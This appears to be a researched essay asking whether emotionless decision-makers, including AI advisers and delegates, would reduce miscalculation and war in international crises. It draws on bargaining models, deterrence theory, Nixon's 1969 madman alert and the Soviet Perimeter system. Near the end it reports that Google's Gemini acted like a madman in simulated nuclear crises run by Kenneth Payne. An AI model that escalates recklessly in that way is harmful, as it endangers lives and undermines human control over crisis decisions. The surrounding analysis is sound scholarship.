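# Would Removing Human Emotion and Bias from Crisis Decisions Reduce Miscalculation?

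## The claim and the terms it depends on

Political scientists usually define an international crisis roughly as a confrontation between states in which leaders see vital interests at stake, little time to respond and a real chance of war. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a data collection covering 445 crises, count a state as being in crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond to it and a high probability of fighting. All three are perceptions, so leaders can be wrong about each.

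They can also be wrong about their rivals. In *War and Misperception* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis gives many cases. In the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. In 1950 China entered the Korean War as American troops moved towards its border. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had seen no danger of this because he assumed the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them.

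Errors like these have led some people to hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve military decisions by reducing the influence of human error and emotion. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) describe this hope in *Human vs. Machine* but urge caution. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports researchers' view that AI brings an "unemotional perspective" to a confrontation like the one over Cuba in 1962, but should complement human judgement rather than replace it.

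Put as strongly as its supporters could put it, the argument runs like this. War between major powers is so ruinous that hardly any leader wants it. When it comes close, the usual reason is that somebody who is frightened, tired or angry, with hours or minutes to decide, has misread the other side. A decision-maker with no fear, no pride to defend and no favourite theory would misread less, and would therefore start fewer wars. That argument has four steps:

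1. Emotion and bias cause the errors that matter in crises.
2. The AI system that takes over the judgement, or part of it, lacks that emotion and bias.
3. Fewer errors mean less war.
4. Nothing that used to restrain leaders disappears along with the emotion.

Each step can fail while the other three hold. Leaders may err because the rival hides its plans, and a perfectly calm reasoner with the same information would then err too. The AI system may also have its own biases. McDermott (2026) warns in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that models built from human input often magnify human biases.

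Wars can also begin without a mistake. According to the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, societies fight when they or their leaders ignore the losses war brings or are willing to accept them, and better judgement does not change that willingness. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024) raises the possibility that a government considering war could use AI to estimate its chance of success. A sound estimate would encourage an attack that was likely to succeed, as well as discouraging a hopeless one.

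McDermott describes the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as an "emotional safeguard" against nuclear use, one that weakens as the people who witnessed the bombings die. The nuclear taboo is a related norm that treats using nuclear weapons as unthinkable, regardless of the expected consequences. If dread and revulsion help keep the peace, a decision-maker without them lacks one of the restraints on nuclear use.

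### Misperception, miscalculation and escalation

A misperception is a false belief about a rival's intentions, capabilities or view of oneself. Jervis uses the term broadly enough to include misjudged consequences. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) limit it to imperfect observation of what an adversary has done and distinguish it from mistrust, which is uncertainty about the adversary's preferences or capabilities. This distinction matters for the first step of the argument because a leader who is unsure what a rival wants has made no error, but in their models that uncertainty can still lead to conflict.

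A miscalculation is a decision that someone would not have made with a correct estimate of a rival's aims, strength or likely response. Many misperceptions do not cause miscalculations. Japan's leaders in 1941 wrongly believed that the United States would settle for a limited war, and so overrated their chance of winning. Jervis argues that they would probably have attacked even with a correct estimate, because the alternative was to give up dominating China, and they equated that loss with the end of national survival.

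States can also misperceive each other in opposite ways. An aggressive state may underestimate its opponents' willingness to fight. The remedy is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. Deterrence depends on credibility, the degree to which the rival believes that the threat will be carried out. Or two states with bridgeable differences may each exaggerate the other's hostility. This can start a spiral, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and provoke more of the same. A threat that helps in the first case makes the second worse. Jervis observes that supporters of firmness and supporters of conciliation mostly disagree about what the other state wants, a question that composure alone does not settle.

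Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a side knowingly crosses a line, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. It is inadvertent when a side acts deliberately but escalates the conflict without meaning to, as the United States did when its forces advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950. It is accidental when it starts from an act that nobody intended, such as the German bombing of London in August 1940 by crews who had missed their targets, which Britain answered with a raid on Berlin the following night.

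Better judgement bears most directly on inadvertent war. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This counts against the idea that leaders stumble into wars they are trying to avoid. It counts less against concerns about miscalculation in general, because a leader can formally authorise a war based on a false estimate.

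### Bias, random error and emotion

Bias is error that leans in a predictable direction. Random error, or noise, scatters judgements without leaning. Suppose that the true chance of a rival fighting over some island is 40 percent. Three advisers in one ministry put it at 20, 25 and 30 percent. Their average is 25, so they share a bias of 15 points towards optimism. Three advisers in another ministry say 10, 40 and 70. Their average is exactly right and they have no bias, but two of the three are badly wrong. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in one formula:

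average squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures how widely the estimates spread around their average. The sum is 225 + 17, or about 242, for the first ministry and 0 + 600 for the second. On this measure, a leader who picks one adviser at random would do better with the biased ministry. The unbiased ministry would be better for a leader who averages all three estimates, because averaging cancels the spread but not a shared bias.

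*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separated bias from noise in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, and found that reducing noise played a surprising part in making forecasters better. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by the same group, found that simple averaging improves geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Some of the improvement that seems to come from removing human bias may therefore come from reducing human inconsistency, which a government could also do by asking more people. An AI system can also be noisy, biased or both, and if every ministry consults the same one, its bias reaches all of them at once.

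Emotion is also distinct from bias, so removing emotion does not guarantee removing bias. A calm person can be biased. McDermott cites the finding that people who interview job candidates stay confident in their impressions even when they know how poorly such impressions predict performance. Neither this bias, nor overconfidence, nor the habit of underestimating how long a plan will take requires fear or anger. Fear doesn't necessarily make a judgement wrong, either. A minister who panics at a report of incoming missiles is right to believe it if the missiles are real. Emotion and bias do often occur together, since overconfidence, on McDermott's account, pushes people towards quick judgements based on feeling, but she adds that such judgements work well most of the time.

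The source of the emotion also matters. Psychologists distinguish integral emotion, which the decision itself arouses, from incidental emotion, which a person carries in from elsewhere. A president's fear is integral when it arises because the rival has put its missiles on alert. Irritability from a scandal at home or a sleepless night is incidental, because it has nothing to do with the rival, even if it affects the decision. Removing incidental emotion seems beneficial, with little downside. The effect of removing integral fear is harder to judge, because such fear can distort a leader's reading of the danger but can also be how the leader registers how much is at stake.

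### Accuracy and restraint

Any decision-maker in a crisis, human or artificial, can be judged on accuracy and restraint. Accuracy means reading the situation correctly, and restraint means holding back from force, or from more force, when it is available. A hypothetical case shows why an accurate decision-maker may not be restrained.

Suppose a neighbouring state has massed troops on the border, and a leader must strike first or wait. Striking first causes 40 units of damage. Waiting causes 100 if the neighbour attacks and none if the troops are only on exercise. A leader who wants to minimise expected damage will therefore strike if they put the chance of attack above 40 percent. Suppose the true chance is 70 percent. An accurate leader expects waiting to cause 70 units of damage, and strikes. A complacent leader who puts the chance at 20 percent expects it to cause 20, and waits. Striking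 makes war certain, while waiting leaves a 30 percent chance that the troops go home, so the more accurate leader is more likely to end up at war.

In the reverse case, the true chance is 20 percent but a frightened leader believes it is 70, and the error causes a war that an accurate estimate would have prevented. People who expect calm machines to keep the peace have this second case in mind. There is some reason to think it is the more common one, since Jervis judges that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. He also warns that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so leaders whose misjudgements kept them out of a war are likely to be missing from the record.

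The first case has a real counterpart. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when the military balance favoured them and they might have won fairly quickly. Greater accuracy would have led to less restraint and possibly far fewer deaths. Restraint therefore doesn't always produce a good outcome, and a decision-maker that scores well on either accuracy or restraint may deserve to score badly on the other.

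### Advisers and delegates

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A language model has no body to react to stress and no career to protect, but it has learned from what people wrote, including their threats, grievances and theories of victory. If it reproduces the reasoning of a vengeful strategist, it can do harm in a crisis whether or not it has anything that deserves to be called emotion.

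An AI adviser makes recommendations to a person who decides, while an AI delegate chooses or negotiates on a leader's behalf, within the leader's instructions. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, explored both roles in a workshop about an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When they offered the experts a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options and explained the likely consequences, the experts wanted to know how it worked and to weigh its advice against that of human advisers. An adviser of this kind can only change what the leader knows or considers, and does not remove the leader's fear or pride.

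The workshop also assumed that China had built an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed people from it. Such a system is close to a delegate. It removes human emotion from the moment of choice, although its instructions may still carry the emotion of whoever wrote them. The experts found Chinese intentions very difficult to interpret because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a given move. In practice, the two roles can be hard to tell apart. Chivvis and Kavanagh doubt that keeping a person in the loop is enough to stop an AI system from effectively making the decisions if officials trust it too much to contradict it.

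A more modest proposal is to give human leaders more time to decide, which does not require an unemotional decision-maker. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early warning and intelligence could lower the risk of inadvertent escalation if it provided that time, because stress and short deadlines are key features of a nuclear crisis. Some of the time may be spent checking the AI system's output, as the Taiwan workshop suggests.

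### What the evidence can show

Formal models can prove that war is possible or impossible under stated assumptions, but not how often real leaders meet those assumptions. Historical crises are the only source with real stakes, but they are few, and nobody can rerun July 1914 with calmer ministers to see whether the outcome changes. It is also hard to judge whether a leader miscalculated. Jervis points out that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even with all the records open, and that a leader who thought an attack probable was not necessarily wrong if none came. He also distinguishes sound reasoning from correct conclusions. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, read Hitler accurately soon after 1933, but it is unclear whether he had better evidence or arguments than the officials who disagreed with him.

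Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers randomly assign people to be angry or calm, or to see different versions of a scenario. But the participants risk nothing, and few have ever governed. Research on advisory groups comes closer to how governments decide, but makes it harder to isolate causes. Wargames, in which players take the roles of decision-makers in a scripted conflict and face the results of their moves, can include experienced officials, but the samples are small. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 experts, but because they made decisions in teams, the study had only 48 decision-making units. Researchers can run simulations with language models hundreds of times, but the results show how a particular model behaves under particular instructions, and may not hold for its successor or for a real crisis.

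None of these methods can directly measure which qualities in a leader prevent nuclear war, because there is no set of nuclear wars to compare with the crises that ended peacefully. Nuclear-armed states have clashed on a limited scale, as India and Pakistan did at Kargil in 1999, but RAND researchers, in a report excerpted by OODA Loop, note that such states have never fought a major war with each other. That record fits the view that fear has made leaders careful just as well as it fits the view that they have been lucky.

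## Bargaining models of war between leaders who make no errors

One way to test whether emotion and bias cause the errors that matter is to ask whether leaders who had neither would still fight. Political scientists do this with bargaining models, in which two states divide something valuable and either can go to war instead of accepting a deal. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard account of what such leaders would do.

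His starting point is that war is costly even for the winner. Both sides would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting eventually produces. Showing that a leader expected to gain more from a war than it would cost is not enough to explain the war, because some bargain would have given that leader more still. An explanation has to identify what kept the two sides from reaching that bargain.

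Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability 0.5, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. A can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, and so can B. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. If p is A's probability of winning, and the two costs are c(A) and c(B), the range of acceptable shares for A runs

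from p − c(A) to p + c(B)

The width of the range equals the two sides' total losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. These losses are relative to the value of the stake, so they are small for a state that cares intensely about the territory, even if it expects heavy casualties.

The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the stake. Some stakes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but Fearon points out that states can usually add money or concessions on other issues, and that mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that deals both sides prefer to war exist even when the stake cannot be divided, and that the difficulty is getting states to honour them.

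### When both sides expect to win

Mistaken beliefs can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.7, while B puts A's chance at only 0.3. A now insists on a share of at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.4, so no deal is possible. If both sides corrected their estimates to 0.5, they could again agree on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this mutual optimism famous as a cause of war, and it is the strongest argument for expecting better judgement to prevent war.

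Some deal is acceptable to both sides as long as A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by no more than the combined cost of war, here 0.2. If the combined cost exceeds the whole value of the stake, as one would expect of a nuclear war over a disputed island, such a deal exists however much they disagree about who would win. Overconfidence about victory is then harmless in this model, unless leaders also underestimate the cost.

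It also matters whose belief is corrected. Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia made no real concessions because it did not expect the weaker country to attack. Most European observers shared the Russian view. The Japanese had better intelligence on Russian forces and knew how far their own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining their war plan would have ruined it.

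So the disagreement in 1904 came partly from one side's good judgement, and the same can happen in the example. If both states wrongly believe that A's chance is 0.8, they can settle on any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9. If only B then discovers that the true figure is 0.5, it will concede no more than 0.6, while A still demands at least 0.7. An accurate AI adviser could have this effect if only one government consults it.

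Scholars disagree about whether perfectly rational leaders could fight out of mutual optimism. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues that they could not, and illustrates the point with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Suppose each plans to play only with a 4 or better. A 4 can then at best tie, so both should hold out for a 5, and by the same reasoning for a 6. Two sixes would tie and both players would still pay the fee, so neither should play. Likewise, a general who sees that the enemy is willing to fight should suspect that the enemy knows something he doesn't, and lower his estimate of his own chances.

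This result assumes that either side can secure peace by declining to fight. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that a state cannot impose peace on a rival that prefers war to the terms offered. In their model, one state makes an offer without knowing whether the other is strong or weak. War occurs exactly when the first state is confident that its rival is weak but the rival is strong. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, adds that a state eager to fight is not necessarily strong, because it may attack out of deep concern for the outcome even if it expects to lose.

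Real leaders seem to reason less well than Alice and Bob. Fearon knew of no clear instance in which a government lowered its estimate of its own chances because a rival refused to back down, although governments often revised their view of the rival's willingness to fight. He suggested that limits on reasoning may explain disagreements about military strength better than secret information does. This is one scholar's impression of the diplomatic record, but it is encouraging for advocates of AI advisers, because the inference that governments failed to draw requires no secret information. Laboratory evidence of overconfidence also supports his impression.

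Some false estimates are common to nearly everyone. In February 2022 Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on a widely used index. Debs (2024) points out in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that most Western analysts shared Vladimir Putin's expectation that Russia would win quickly. They did not share his grievances, and an AI system trained on their writing would probably have made the same forecast. Debs also shows how rational leaders of unequal states can each see a way to win. The stronger state hopes its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker state hopes to survive that battle and keep fighting until its enemy tires of the war.

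### When one side hides its costs

Two states can agree on the odds of victory and still fight. Suppose, as before, that A's true probability of winning is 0.5 and its cost of war is 0.1. B's cost is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 otherwise, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B must accept it or fight. A high-cost B will accept a demand of up to 0.8, but a low-cost B will accept only up to 0.6.

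| A's demand | If B's cost is high (60%) | If B's cost is low (40%) | A's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A gets 0.6 | A gets 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | A gets 0.8 | war, worth 0.4 to A | 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 |

A does best by demanding 0.8, and war follows 40 percent of the time. When war occurs, A has miscalculated, but it has no bias and has reasoned correctly from what it knew, so better judgement would not reduce the risk. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that explaining why one particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

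B could tell A that its cost is low, but A would have no reason to believe it, because a B with a high cost would say the same thing in the hope that A would ask for 0.6 instead of 0.8. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, announcements alone generally leave the risk of war unchanged. A message is informative only if a less determined state would not want to send it. Mobilising troops works as a message partly because it creates a real risk of war, so calm governments may take that risk on purpose to show that they are not bluffing.

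AI might improve A's information about B, which is different from improving A's judgement. Suppose A's intelligence service acquires a method that identifies B's cost correctly 80 percent of the time. A now demands 0.8 only when the method indicates a high cost. War occurs only when B's cost is low but the method indicates a high one, which happens in 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, of cases.

The same method can also make war more likely. Suppose the chance that B has the high cost is 0.4 instead of 0.6. Without the method, demanding 0.8 is worth only 0.56 to A, so A demands the safe 0.6 and there is no war. With the method, A judges B's cost more accurately on average and trusts an indication of high cost enough to demand 0.8. War follows when the method mistakes a low cost for a high one, which happens 12 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.2).

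### Fear as a cost of war

Now go back to the original odds, with a 60 percent chance that B's cost is high, and let fear raise A's felt cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3. War is then worth 0.2 to A, and the risky demand is worth

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

That is less than the safe 0.6, so A asks for 0.6 and there is peace. A switches to this safe demand once the felt cost passes 0.2. A's estimate of B is the same throughout, so removing the fear brings back a 40 percent risk of war without correcting any belief. In Fearon's general proof, where B's cost can take any value in a continuous range, the risk of war is likewise always above zero once A's own cost is small enough.

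Whether this fear is a bias depends on the war's true cost. If the true cost is 0.1, the frightened A gives up 0.04 on average by not gambling. B gains 0.12, because it either makes a smaller concession or avoids a war. If the true cost is 0.3, and a cool planner estimated 0.1 by leaving out losses that are hard to quantify, the fear corrects the planner's error.

Fear can also weaken a leader's bargaining position. If B made the demand and knew of A's fear, B could leave A with 0.2 instead of 0.4. The example assumes that fear only makes war less attractive, so it leaves out the frightened leader who strikes first because they overestimate the chance of being attacked.

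### Anger and what it tells the other side

Modelling anger requires more than one round, because anger is a response to something the other side has done. Schnakenberg and Wayne's *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024) presents a model in which members of two groups take turns. Each player sees only what the previous player, from the other group, did. They respond to it, then choose between aggression and conciliation towards the next player. Friendly players want to match what the other side does, while Hostile players always prefer aggression. Players cannot see which type they are facing, and an act meant as conciliatory sometimes turns out aggressive by mistake.

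A player becomes angry when the outcome is worse than expected and the other side seems to blame:

anger = prior chance of good treatment × chance that the bad treatment was deliberate

Someone who saw an 80 percent chance of good treatment, and who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bad treatment was deliberate, has an anger level of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Someone who was certain the other side would be aggressive has an anger level of zero. Angry players get satisfaction from the other side's losses and will give up some of their own gains to inflict them, in an amount that depends on their group's sensitivity to anger.

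In Schnakenberg and Wayne's model, raising one group's sensitivity makes its Friendly members retaliate more often and Friendly members of the other group retaliate less often. The latter learn less from an aggressive act by a group known for its temper, since the act may reflect passing anger rather than lasting hostility. They also expect more aggression, so it angers them less. This effect is separate from the idea that anger deters by making threats believable.

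Despite the rival's caution, a Friendly group that becomes more prone to anger faces aggression more often in the long run. The effect is limited, because players who came to expect permanent conflict would no longer be disappointed by it, and their anger would fade. Still, in the model, making one Friendly group less prone to anger reduces the aggression it faces.

The same logic suggests a complication for AI delegates, which Schnakenberg and Wayne do not model. If a government known for its temper handed its decisions to an AI known to have none, its rival could no longer attribute an aggressive act to anger and would have more reason to read it as hostile, even if it was a mistake. This depends on the rival knowing how prone to anger the other side is. Schnakenberg and Wayne leave fear, which responds to different features of a situation, to future work.

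### Promises that nobody can enforce

Better judgement does least to prevent war when states understand each other perfectly but cannot rely on each other's promises. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both states would prefer some deal to war, but one of them would have an incentive to break the deal later, and no higher authority could enforce it.

Fearon's model of preventive war has infinitely many periods, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose A and B divide a territory's income, worth 1 each year, this year and again next year. A war this year would settle both divisions and cost each side 0.1. A's probability of winning is 0.2 now but will be 0.9 next year, when it has finished rearming.

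If B fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, A will be strong enough next year to demand everything, so B can get at most all of this year's income, which is 1. B therefore attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.8 each year, since B would get 1.6 instead of 1.5 and A would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But A cannot commit to keeping that deal once it is strong.

Neither state has misjudged anything. B attacks because it accurately forecasts A's rearmament. If B had failed to notice the rearmament, it would have stayed at peace this year.

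A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if B does, with costs again at 0.1 each. A needs at least 0.55 to hold back, and B will concede at most 0.45. The range disappears because the first-strike advantage, 0.3, exceeds the combined cost of war, 0.2. Fearon doubts that states often face this extreme case. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to narrow the range, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

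Powell traces both problems, along with disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever gained it, to large and rapid shifts in power. He also thinks that researchers have relied too heavily on hidden information. Their models usually imply that once a state knows how much it must concede to avoid war, it would rather concede than fight. Britain in 1939 does not fit these models, because what its leaders learned about Hitler made war more likely. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident, though not certain, that they were dealing with someone they were unwilling to satisfy. Days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

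Commitment problems have remedies. A rising state can have reason to give up some of its new strength so that its rival no longer needs to attack. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. A calm adviser might propose such a bargain sooner than a proud minister, but the rising state would still have to accept the loss of relative power.

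## Emotion as a source of credible threats

In the bargaining models, a state carries out its threat to fight because war would leave it better off than the deal on offer. But a country destroyed by a nuclear first strike cannot rebuild its cities by firing back. A leader who only weighed gains and losses might see no point in retaliating, and an attacker who expected this would have less to fear. If retaliation is believable because the victim would be enraged, a decision-maker without rage could invite the attack.

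Suppose state A can launch a first strike against state B. If the strike succeeds, A gains 10 by getting rid of a rival, and B loses 100. If B fires back, A loses 100 as well, and B loses another 5 because A then fires its remaining weapons.

| | A's result | B's result, counting only material losses | B's result if revenge is worth 20 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A strikes, B does nothing | 10 | −100 | −100 |
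| A strikes, B retaliates | −100 | −105 | −85 |

If A strikes, a calculating B does nothing, because it prefers −100 to the −105 it would get by retaliating. A therefore strikes. But A holds back if B is vengeful, because B would then value retaliating at −85 and choose it over doing nothing. The vengeful B ends up with 0 instead of −100 and never has to retaliate, but only because A knows it is vengeful.

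A does not need to be certain. If q is the probability that B would retaliate, a first strike is worth

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

This is negative once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent, so a slight suspicion that B's leaders would want revenge is enough to protect B.

The example assumes that the first strike leaves B nothing to save. If some cities survived, even a calculating B might destroy a few targets to bargain for their safety. Without emotion, retaliation is hardest to threaten credibly when the first strike would destroy almost everything.

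### The advantage of being unable to stop oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling called the general idea the rationality of irrationality. People can benefit from being unable to act in their own interest, provided the other side knows they can't. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

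The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make threats credible in ordinary life. In one example, a thief considers stealing a briefcase worth 200 dollars. Going to court would cost the owner 300 dollars in lost earnings, so an owner who only counted money would let the matter drop. If the owner is known for losing his temper, the thief expects him to go to court anyway and leaves the briefcase alone. Frank stressed that other people must be able to recognise the temper, and that faces and voices help because they are hard to fake.

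Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) makes a similar argument and separates anger and gratitude, which respond to what the other person has done, from standing malice or goodwill. The difference matters for deterrence because a rival's violence gives others a reason not to attack only if they can avoid it by not attacking.

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*. They argue that the desire for revenge evolved because it discouraged exploitation, but that people take revenge because they expect it to feel good, not to deter anyone. Brain studies show activity in reward centres when people anticipate retaliating, although in some experiments most people felt worse afterwards. On this account, others believe a threat of retaliation because nobody has to calculate before carrying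 it out.

They distinguish revenge from tit-for-tat punishment, which they associate with anger. The punisher responds in proportion and is satisfied once the offender understands the wrong. The avenger, moved by hatred, wants the offender to suffer and does not care about proportion. Tit-for-tat suits limited wars because it allows a settlement, while the desire for revenge makes an all-out second strike believable. That desire would also explain why states post small groups of soldiers on an ally's territory. The soldiers could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would give the country that sent them an emotional reason to fight.

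The argument is theoretical, and nobody can test it against a real second strike because there has never been one. Its central claim is that hardly anyone doubts that retaliation would follow. Deterrence doesn't require that much certainty, since a 9 percent chance of retaliation was enough in the example. But if a government convinced its rivals that it had handed the decision to a pure calculator, their estimate of that chance could fall below 9 percent.

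The threat of revenge can also harm the side that fears it. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi warn that leaders may mistake an angry opponent for a hateful one and miss a chance to compromise. They cite experiments on the Arab-Israeli conflict in which inducing anger increased people's support for compromise in negotiations, while inducing hatred reduced it.

### Threats that leave something to chance

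In Schelling's other solution, a state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war takes steps that make one more likely, such as putting its forces on alert, and leaves the rival to decide whether to live with the danger. He compared this to two mountain climbers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip.

How much risk a challenger will accept depends on three values: W, the result if it gets its way; Y, the result if it yields; and D, the result of disaster. It backs down when the probability of disaster exceeds

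(W − Y) / (W − D)

With W = 10, Y = 0 and D = −100, the limit is 10/110, or about 9 percent. If the challenger is a proud leader to whom yielding feels like a loss of 20 (Y = −20), the limit rises to 30/110, or 27 percent. Pride makes this leader harder to intimidate and also more likely to end up in the disaster.

The side making the threat runs the same risk and can tolerate only so much of it. Success can also make the method look safer than it is. A government that wins ten crises by running a 5 percent risk of disaster in each has taken about a 40 percent chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

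Anger and panic can make a crisis slip out of control, so a calm AI delegate would remove one source of risk and, with it, some of its government's bargaining power. Other sources of risk would remain, since the government could still raise the alert level and the delegate itself could recommend doing so.

### Nixon's alert and leaders with a reputation for madness

In 1969 President Richard Nixon tried to use the rationality of irrationality. He explained his "madman theory" to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, saying he wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. Aides would spread the word that nobody could restrain him when he was angry.

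*Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. On 27 September Nixon telephoned his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, during a meeting with the Soviet ambassador. He and Kissinger had arranged the call so that Kissinger could pass on a warning that the train had left the station. In October Nixon ordered a secret worldwide alert that lasted nearly three weeks. Bombers went to higher readiness, the navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could, and late in the month the air force ordered nuclear-armed flights over eastern Alaska. The commanders who carried out these orders did not know why they had been given. Haldeman wrote in his diary that Kissinger was sending signals to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese.

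The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that Moscow displayed no concern. Burr and Kimball include an American report that the Soviet navy had seen ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, so the Soviets noticed at least part of the alert. They may have missed the rest, not cared, or had less influence over North Vietnam than Nixon thought.

Even the alert's purpose remains uncertain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain it. Burr and Kimball connect the alert to the madman theory, as do Sagan and Suri in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, later published a 1972 memorandum that fits their reading. In it, Kissinger describes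 Nixon's strategy as making the other side think "we might be 'crazy'".

The episode is a weak test of whether rage makes threats believable, because it was a carefully managed imitation of a man out of control. The White House wanted actions that the Soviets would notice without being alarmed, and the Pentagon decided against extra reconnaissance flights because they might cause an incident. This fits Frank's point that an emotion works as a guarantee only if it is hard to fake. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) likewise conclude in Lawfare that leaders find it difficult to persuade anyone they are truly mad, partly because their reputations form early in their time in office.

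Some leaders do acquire a reputation for madness, and it seldom helps them. McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, measured how often news reports described leaders as mad and compared this with their record in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*, published by Good Authority, she reports that the press accused fewer than 8 percent of leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 of insanity even once, and fewer than 2 percent regularly.

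Her corrected results cover 62,384 yearly observations of pairs of leaders. Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness, especially a strong one, even after she accounted for how many disputes those leaders had recently started. The madman theory predicts the opposite. The finding held across many changes to the measure and the sample, although 12 of the 20 observations that influenced it most involved Saddam Hussein.

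McManus also looked at 759 disputes that had already begun. When the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, the target was more likely to respond in kind. This result is less secure because it depends on about 14 disputes and disappears when she measures reputations over five or ten years. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders whose country had less than about 40 percent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. McManus's *Four Types of Madness* (2019) had already suggested that the theory could not simply be called true or false.

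McManus argues that nobody trusts a madman's promise to stay at peace, so giving in to one achieves little. The first example shows how this distrust can outweigh a fear of revenge. Suppose A sees a 20 percent chance that B would retaliate. A first strike is then worth 10 − 22 = −12, and A holds back if it expects B to leave it alone. But if an unprovoked attack by B would mean a loss of 100 for A, waiting becomes the worse choice once A puts the chance of such an attack above 12 percent. A reputation for madness raises the chances of both retaliation and unprovoked attack, whereas a reputation for vengeance raises only the chance of retaliation. McManus's results are therefore evidence against seeming unstable, but they are less relevant to leaders whom others expect to be furious only if attacked.

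A machine without emotions can also act like a madman, as Google's Gemini did in nuclear crises that the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne simulated with language models. The more direct way to replace someone who would retaliate for revenge is to build a machine that retaliates automatically.

### Handing the threat to a machine

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. It treated the lack of a link as a sign that the leaders were dead, and passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker.

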